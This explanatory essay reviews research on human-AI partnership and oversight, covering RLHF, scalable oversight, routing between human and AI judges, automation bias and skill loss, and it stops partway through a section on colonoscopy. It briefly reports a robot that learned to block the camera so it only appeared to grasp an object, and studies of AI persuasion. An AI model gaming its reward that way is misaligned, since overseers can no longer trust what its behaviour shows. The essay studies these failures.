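# Human-AI Partnership in Decisions Beyond Human Experience: What It Can and Cannot Deliver

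## What does it mean to decide beyond human experience?

In a human-AI partnership, a human and an AI system both contribute to one decision. Most partnerships today do work that some people already know how to do, such as reading scans or writing software. For other decisions, people have no such experience to draw on. For example, a group of governments might have to decide whether to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has done this on a global scale. Large volcanic eruptions are a partial analogy, but an eruption soon ends, while a spraying programme might have to run for decades.

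An AI system could compare thousands of simulated spraying schedules for cooling the planet, pick out shifts in rainfall that no analyst would have time to look for, and search a scientific literature too large for any one reader. People could say which outcomes they would accept, including whether a cooler average is worth a weaker monsoon, and they would hold the authority to start or stop the programme. Neither partner could supply a past case, because the AI system and the climatologists both learned from records of a planet that nobody had deliberately cooled.

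The human in a partnership can do four jobs. The first is producing an answer, as when a climatologist makes her own rainfall forecast and the governments compare it with the system's. The second is checking the system's forecast for mistakes. Amazon has reportedly given a checking job like this to its more senior software engineers, who must sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Third, somebody has to decide whose answer counts when two forecasts disagree, either case by case or by a rule the group fixes in advance. Fourth, somebody has to set the goal, because a forecast doesn't include one.

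These jobs call for different abilities. A patient can set the goal of an operation without knowing how to perform it, and a reader can sometimes follow a proof that she would never have found. An excellent forecaster may be very bad at recognizing when another forecast is better than her own, in which case she does harm if she makes the final decision. Saying that a human is "in the loop" doesn't specify which job she does or whether she does it well.

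### Fitts, Licklider and the division of labour

Engineers were asking how to divide tasks between people and machines long before machine learning. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed 11 statements about what people and machines each do best, as part of a plan for research on air traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, date research on this division of tasks, known as function allocation, from that list and note that researchers still cited it sixty years later.

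In six of the statements, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. In five, machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, computing and deducing, and doing many things at once. Fitts and his colleagues added that they could not foresee what engineers would build later, and machines have since become very good at perceiving patterns and recalling information from large stores. The group also doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment well, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive. For air safety, they advised that machines should monitor people, the reverse of what most advocates of human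 oversight of AI now demand.

Their account of judgement has held up better. It holds that a controller can handle an emergency he has never seen before by drawing on earlier cases that resemble it. This implies a limit, since he has less to draw on as situations become less like any earlier case.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a closer forerunner of today's partnerships in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. His proposal also left very improbable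 situations to people, since the computer would have no routine for them.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

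### Where AI systems already exceed experts

Licklider's division of labour works only if people can evaluate what the machine contributes. In some fields they may no longer be able to, because AI systems outperform the experts who would do the evaluating. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that its diagnosis tool, which simulates a panel of clinicians and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The comparison is with generalists, who might refer such patients to a specialist.

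Humans are no longer the only ones who can check work, either. Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California gave 15 language models clinical trial papers in which researchers had deliberately planted methodological errors. The best model found 96 per cent of the errors, while human reviewers had found 27 per cent, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the human figure comes from a 2008 study in which nobody had asked the 607 reviewers to list every error. Many of them may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection.

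An AI partner that advises people can also sway them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A persuasive argument can be wrong, so people who rely on their own sense of which argument is stronger have some reason to worry about this result.

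People keep an advantage in producing new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 autonomous AI agents spent 12 weeks on research themes that people had selected, and published 936 studies. In a blind comparison, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour, but only 20 per cent of them introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers.

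### Four kinds of unprecedented decision

"Beyond human experience" covers several situations, which differ in how, and when, anyone can tell that a decision was right.

In some fields a system performs better than any human, yet a clear score shows how well it has done. Go is the standard example. Computers overtook the best players in 2016, and superhuman programs have been widely available since 2017, according to *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025). TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player, doubts that human experts have gained much from these programs. A program may choose a move that every professional would have rejected, but even a beginner can tell who won the game.

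Other problems have answers that nobody could find but that people can check. A mathematical proof may depend on an idea that no mathematician had, and a reader can in principle still check it line by line. But according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, researchers may need years to check the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI published in 2026.

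The cooling programme is different again, because its outcome comes late and only once. A right answer may well exist, but the governments must choose before they can see it. They also cannot repeat the experiment without the spraying, so even in fifty years scientists would be arguing about what the weather would otherwise have been. A good record on short-range forecasts would be some evidence for trusting a system here, but it is hard to say how much.

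In the last kind of decision, the goal itself is unsettled. For example, if a society could choose the temperament of its future members, it might make them calmer or more ambitious. Even with a perfect forecast of each option's effects, people would still be unsure which to prefer, and citizens who later looked back would judge the choice with the temperaments it had given them. People would have no score or proof to check the decision against, and waiting would not provide one.

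Real decisions mix these. In the cooling case, tomorrow's temperature forecast has a clear score, and engineers can check the calculation showing that an aircraft can carry its load. But the climate's response takes decades, and governments may never agree on what temperature they want.

### How a system learns from human approval

The same differences affect how engineers can train a system. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour and adjusts itself to increase a number called the reward. In Go, the program gets the reward by winning. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for tidying a table or giving good advice, so engineers can use people's approval instead.

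Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method in three processes that run side by side. The system acts, at first at random. A person watches two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score, and the system then trains to raise its predicted score. If the scores in clip A add up to a and those in clip B add up to b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

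P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

When the totals are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point for A makes it about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. The reward model adjusts its scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The method takes little human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which one person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but this produced a less elegant backflip. With language models, the person compares written answers instead of video clips, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

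The judge only needed to recognise the better attempt at a backflip, not perform or program one. Training on human approval can therefore produce a system that outperforms its teachers, and in some of the simulated tasks the agents did reach superhuman performance. But approval is not a dependable guide beyond what the teachers can recognise, because the system is trained on a prediction of what a judge will approve rather than on the goal itself. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers knew what grasping looks like, they could fix this by adding thick white lines to help the judges estimate depth.

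Collecting more judgements tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that judges share. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless judges by assuming a 10 per cent chance that any response was random. But if judges consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model that best fits their choices will score confidence above accuracy, and training will push the system towards confidence. Replacing the human judge with another AI system is now common, but this also has problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as sometimes brittle or exploitable.

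Unprecedented decisions add a further difficulty, distribution shift, a difference between the situations a judge or model learned from and those encountered later. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose rules of thumb, learned on a factory floor, may not be safe enough in an office. The reward model can fail in the same way because it was trained only on comparisons that people made. People can too, since a climatologist's sense of a plausible forecast comes from the climate she has studied.

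### Human oversight and scalable oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the means to take it. An overseer who has the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means provides what they call an illusion of control. They distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. At the next, the person spots individual errors and overrides them. At the highest, the person intervenes on errors, and only on errors, so reliably that human and system together do better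 than either alone.

That definition does not guarantee that the overseer knows enough. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, took up this problem in 2016, at first as one of limited human attention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the term scalable oversight for the problem of getting a system to respect goals that are impractical to evaluate often during training. For example, a cleaning robot would annoy its users if it asked about every object. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the term as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. More human attention would solve the 2016 problem but might not solve this one. The term now also covers proposed methods for such supervision,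 which often give the weaker judge AI assistance.

To study the problem before such systems existed, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which a model's knowledge falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it, and experts, who know more, mark the results. Their trial used answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions, or questions on a long story that they had only five minutes to consult, while chatting with an unreliable model. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions and results from four people per task. The researchers had excluded one other participant per task who did better alone than the model.

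The result is encouraging for work in which experts exist but are scarce. The cooling programme has no experts who could supply the correct answers, so a method that succeeded with answer keys would have to work without them. Researchers have since made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

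## Do human-AI teams outperform the better partner?

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an unreliable model outscored both the model alone and people alone. A team that beats its better member shows synergy. Augmentation only requires the team to beat the human working alone.

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it outperforms the human alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the human and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor makes fewer mistakes with an AI system than without it, but still more than the system makes by itself. This is augmentation without synergy, and her patients would get more accurate diagnoses if she left the decision to the system. A hospital still has good reason to aim for augmentation where the law requires a human decision. But a partnership would need synergy to answer questions that neither partner can answer alone.

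### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. MIT Sloan (2024) called it the first large-scale meta-analysis of when such combinations are useful.

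The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much scores typically vary between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
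| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better partner, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team against the better partner, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Team against the better partner, human stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better partner, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the teams showed augmentation but not synergy. On the measures the experimenters chose, using the stronger partner alone would have been better.

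Participants chose from a fixed set of options in the decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text, in the creation tasks. The estimated gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves much routine filling-in, which a person can hand to the AI while supplying the idea herself.

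Which partner was stronger mattered more. One research team used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent with the AI's advice. The advice helped people in both cases, but on the hotel reviews the team was four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer over the machine's, but the experiments did not test this directly.

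The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none of the experiments could have used a model from the past three years. The averages may have shifted, but the split between tasks where the human was stronger and tasks where the AI was stronger has probably become more relevant, because AI is now the stronger partner on many more tasks.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the collection, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so there is less evidence about other ways of sharing work. Only three experiments divided a task into parts beforehand and gave each part to a fixed partner. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether this helps or hurts. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favoured studies reporting augmentation, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. A single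 accuracy score treats all mistakes as equal, but a human who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents a few disastrous errors.

### Learning what the partner is good at

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recoded all 74 studies and found that the typical one consisted of a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers.

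Ten of the studies included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effects. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be because an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need to see some convincing answers fail before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

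That contrast depends on only 24 effects with both explanations and feedback, and the interval around their average (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered.

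They also looked at individual trials from three studies that had published them. Where useful signals were available, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was better than they were. This can bring a team up to the AI's level. To exceed it, people must also learn which cases the AI gets wrong, which requires prompt, accurate feedback. In the cooling example, governments would wait decades for that feedback.

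### The arithmetic of two judges

If a human is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, no amount of practice with feedback will produce synergy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the arithmetic of differences between human and AI errors and measures its terms on 3,957 questions. The questions included checking facts, judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and deciding whether a model was lying. The researchers recruited 416 people online and used the most common response among three people working without AI help as the unaided human answer.

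Each question ends in one of four ways: both partners are right, both are wrong, only the human is right, or only the AI is right. The share on which only the human is right is the opportunity, Ω. The share on which only the AI is right is the risk, R. Complementarity exists to the extent that both are above zero. To get from the AI's accuracy to the human's, add the questions that only the human answers correctly and take away those that only the AI does:

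Human accuracy = AI accuracy + Ω − R

With Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI, the figures were 62.5 = 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5. The partners were about equally good overall, but they did well on different questions.

A router decides, for each question, whose answer counts. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either partner had it. Its accuracy would be 78.0 per cent, the AI's 65.3 plus the opportunity of 12.7. The human's 62.5 plus 15.5 gives the same total. The gain over the better partner is therefore the smaller of the two shares, min(Ω, R), which here is 12.7 points.

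No real router is perfect, because it can't see which questions are opportunities and which are risks. Let t be the share of opportunity questions that it sends to the human, and f the share of risk questions that it sends there by mistake. Then

Gain over the AI alone = tΩ − fR

The gain is positive only if t is greater than f × R/Ω. Here R/Ω is 15.5/12.7, so t must exceed about 1.2f. A router that found half the opportunities and misdirected a fifth of the risks would gain 6.35 − 3.10, or about 3.3 points. Routing each question by coin toss would lose 1.4 points. Routing does not affect the gain on questions that both partners get right or both get wrong.

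Even when partners are equally accurate, the possible gain from teaming them depends on how much their errors overlap. If human and AI errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong, or 21.7 per cent of all questions. The actual share of all questions was nine points lower because hard questions tended to be hard for both. The errors of two AI systems overlapped even more. A perfect router between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached 74.9 per cent accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 78 to 79 per cent between either model and a person. So a person of ordinary ability can be a more useful second opinion than another strong model.

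These figures exclude tests on which a screening model scored 70 per cent or more, because the researchers wanted tasks with room for improvement. The 12.7 per cent is therefore an estimate for work that is still hard for AI, and it would be much lower for AI work in general.

### When the AI pulls far ahead

Suppose the AI's accuracy rises to 95 per cent while the human stays at 62.5 per cent and still gets 36.7 per cent of the AI's errors right, as people did in the study. That last figure could change, because the AI's few remaining errors might be easier or harder for people than the old ones.

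| Outcome | Measured by Shi and colleagues | Illustration: AI at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| Only the human right (Ω) | 12.7% | 1.8% |
| Only the AI right (R) | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 3.2% |

Now t must exceed about 19f. Even a router that found every opportunity would do more harm than good if it also sent more than about 5 per cent of the risk questions to the human. When exactly one partner is right in the illustration, it is the human only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent in the measured case, so overruling the AI requires a very good reason. The largest possible gain is also smaller, at 1.8 points, but it would remove more than a third of the AI's remaining errors, which could matter a great deal if those errors were serious.

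An AI that scores 95 per cent is already realistic for some checking work. Shi and colleagues dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the screening model scored 95.8 per cent on it.

The arithmetic also suggests a reason for the reversal in the meta-analysis beyond the one Vaccaro and colleagues gave. A person who makes the final decision starts from her own answer and changes it when the advice persuades her. If she is the stronger partner, she starts from the better source and needs to make only a few good changes for the team to outperform her. If the AI is stronger, each answer she keeps without good reason tends to pull the team below the AI's level. The same skill at judging advice could therefore produce synergy in the first case and a loss in the second.

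In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that the programs protected both players from tactical blunders, which left them free to plan strategy but also removed his advantage in calculation.

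In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, against rivals who included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in getting the programs to examine the right positions deeply. Their win is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who are good at a task can judge when to trust a machine, since neither could have played as well as the programs.

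The human contribution probably shrank over the decade or so after 2005, with no clear date on which it ended. Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016) reports 53 wins for human-engine teams and 42 for unaided engines in a 2014 tournament. By one account, an unaided engine finished ahead of every team in a similar event in 2017. But entrants differed in hardware and preparation as well as in human skill, so a win for a team doesn't prove that the human made the difference. In top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, the great majority of games now end in draws. People might still be adding something there, but the engines leave so little to correct that the results can hardly show it.

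### Routing by confidence

A simple routing rule sends a question to the human when the AI is unsure of its answer. Three studies have tried this with language models, but they are not independent tests because Rishub Jain worked on all of them.

The rule worked in the earliest of the three, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind. They checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. For each sentence, their AI checker searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, while people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, were right on 80.6 per cent when several of them voted.

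On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the order reversed, with the checker right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority right 71.3 per cent. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent. People were about 11 points better on these sentences, which made up about 15 per cent of the total, and this accounts for the gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the 89.3 per cent figure is probably a little high.

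The gain almost disappeared on a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an assistant might be manipulating its user. They set aside one source because the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got 98.3 per cent of it right. They used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to tune the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

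On those questions the AI scored 68.9 per cent, the human majority 49.9 per cent and the best routing rule 69.3 per cent. The rule's gain of 0.4 points over the AI is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so we can't tell from the result whether there was a small benefit or none.

Part of the difficulty was that the opportunity was small relative to the risk. The human was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. If that share holds for the test questions, the risk was about 28 per cent, and t had to exceed roughly 3f. The AI's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on the tasks about deception, where it mattered most. The participants were not experts, and the instructions let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as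 they did not rely on AI exclusively. Specialists, or people working without AI, might have made more useful partners.

Shi and colleagues had far more room to improve on the better partner, but achieved almost none of that gain. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment method and human-AI pairing, with several routing rules for each. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, which makes routing look better than it would in use, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner. However, they compared routing with whichever partner turned out stronger, which nobody would know for certain in advance.

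Confidence was somewhat informative. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. For the human committees, with agreement among members as the measure of confidence, the figure was 64 per cent. But a router has to identify the cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right, not just those in which the AI is likely to be wrong. On nearly two-thirds of Sonnet's errors, the humans were wrong too.

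The researchers also tried routing questions by subject matter. They gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, a list of the kinds of question on which people had done better in Xu and colleagues' study, such as those about social manipulation. The model then chose a partner based only on the question. This routing scored about a point below the AI on average. On the lie-detection questions, it beat the AI by around five points but trailed the human committees by six or seven. Rules about which partner does better on which kinds of question do not seem to transfer easily from one set of tasks to another.

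### Helping the human without spoiling her judgement

Routing leaves the human's answer unchanged, while the other approach tries to improve it by letting the AI assist the person before she decides. This help can make her more accurate but a worse partner if it mostly brings her answers into line with the AI's.

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on sentences that were hard for their checker. A separate group of about 70 people used each form, and another group worked unaided. Some people saw only the checker's search results and selected quotations. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these. Another form presented two opposing cases side by side, as in a debate, and made little difference.

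Only the quotations with search results improved accuracy overall. When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 85 per cent when the checker was right, but people over-relied on it and fell below their unaided accuracy when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit.

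The team then collected more judgements with the evidence display and combined them with the checker's verdicts by the same routing rule. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the humans were unaided. Practice may explain part of that difference, because the unaided judgements came from an earlier round and people from earlier rounds could take part in the later one.

By the next round, unaided individuals had improved with practice from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set. The evidence display no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with verdict and confidence made performance worse. Routing to these practised, unaided people still reached 90.3 per cent, better than the checker alone. The benefit of routing therefore outlasted the benefit of assistance, and a display that suits beginners may need to change or disappear as they improve.

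Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. Average individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People had mainly learned the AI's correct answers, which a router could have obtained by sending those questions to the AI.

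They also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with long texts and factual searches. On the deception tasks it produced no correct answers, though the sample had only 17 such questions. The AI had divided up the topic of each conversation, so people received questions about gardening advice, for example, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

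Shi and colleagues adapted both methods to guard against these problems. They showed people up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence. They also had the model explain how each subtask related to the original question. Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent unaided to 61.7 with the candidate answers and 64.5 with the subtasks.

People were almost as accurate on average as before, but they had become much less useful for correcting the AI. With the candidate answers, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. With the subtasks, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on Gemini's errors and rose by 11.5 points on the rest. On the Sonnet figures, the opportunity shrinks from 12.7 to about 7 per cent, which lowers the accuracy of a perfect router from 78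 to about 72 per cent.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran each condition as a separate study and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Some of the difference may therefore come from who took part. The assistants also had no web search, while the benchmark AI systems did on the factual tasks. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with the candidate answers. Assistance did raise accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but the overall pattern agrees with Jain and colleagues' earlier finding, which came from groups the researchers had divided in advance.

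In many sessions, the design left people little to do except agree with the AI. On questions about cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of the sessions it left none open. The candidate answers gave people a real choice, but they made little use of it. When the AI's favourite answer was wrong and another candidate was right, the correct answer was on the screen with a reason beside it, and nothing showed which candidate the AI favoured. Even so, people who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11 per cent of the time on the lie-detection questions and 16 per cent on questions about which reply a user had preferred.

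## Why do human reviewers miss machine errors?

In the studies by Shi and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. That AI was wrong on about a third of the questions, but a reviewer of a highly reliable system may go for days without finding an error, and her attention drifts. She gets used to agreeing and stops working out her own answer before she reads the system's. Her skill then fades from lack of practice, and she is likely to miss a serious error when one comes.

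Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who distrust human operators automate every task they can and leave the operators the rest. The remaining work usually includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore have to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

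Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also deteriorate without use, and operators take over only when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

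Bainbridge also raised a problem that applies directly to decisions beyond human experience. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. An operator can at best judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why they should trust the operator's judgement of the result, which is why she called the operator's task impossible.

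She drew on studies of industrial operators and did not test the whole sequence. Later experiments have tested parts of it separately.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The experiment involved no AI, but someone reviewing a system that errs once in a hundred cases faces a similar search.

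Reviewers who receive AI advice are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They may follow a faulty prompt, or fail to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports error rates of about 55 per cent among professional pilots in older flight-simulator studies, in scenarios where they had the information needed to catch the error.

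A reviewer may never learn how much checking the system needs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors can remain unsure indefinitely whether the machine is better than they are. They learn the truth mainly about the cases they verify, and they verify too few to correct a mistaken impression.

### Cognitive surrender

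In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly tested the step in which a reviewer stops forming her own view. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

Their three experiments at the Wharton School used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

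In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven puzzles unaided and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time. People without ChatGPT got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

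Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed it about 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without help. The drop in accuracy of about 14 points is a better measure. People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent compared with 65 per cent), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. This is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

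In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. They still got only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles right when the AI was faulty, compared with 64.2 per cent when they attempted a puzzle without it. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

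An assistant that is wrong half the time is very different from a reliable one, and the puzzles had low stakes. Deferring to a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may be sensible, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is sometimes the best policy. Deference becomes over-reliance when a person accepts an answer despite having good reason to reject it.

Reliance may also build up over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made people less able to notice even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

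### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

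Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the difference.

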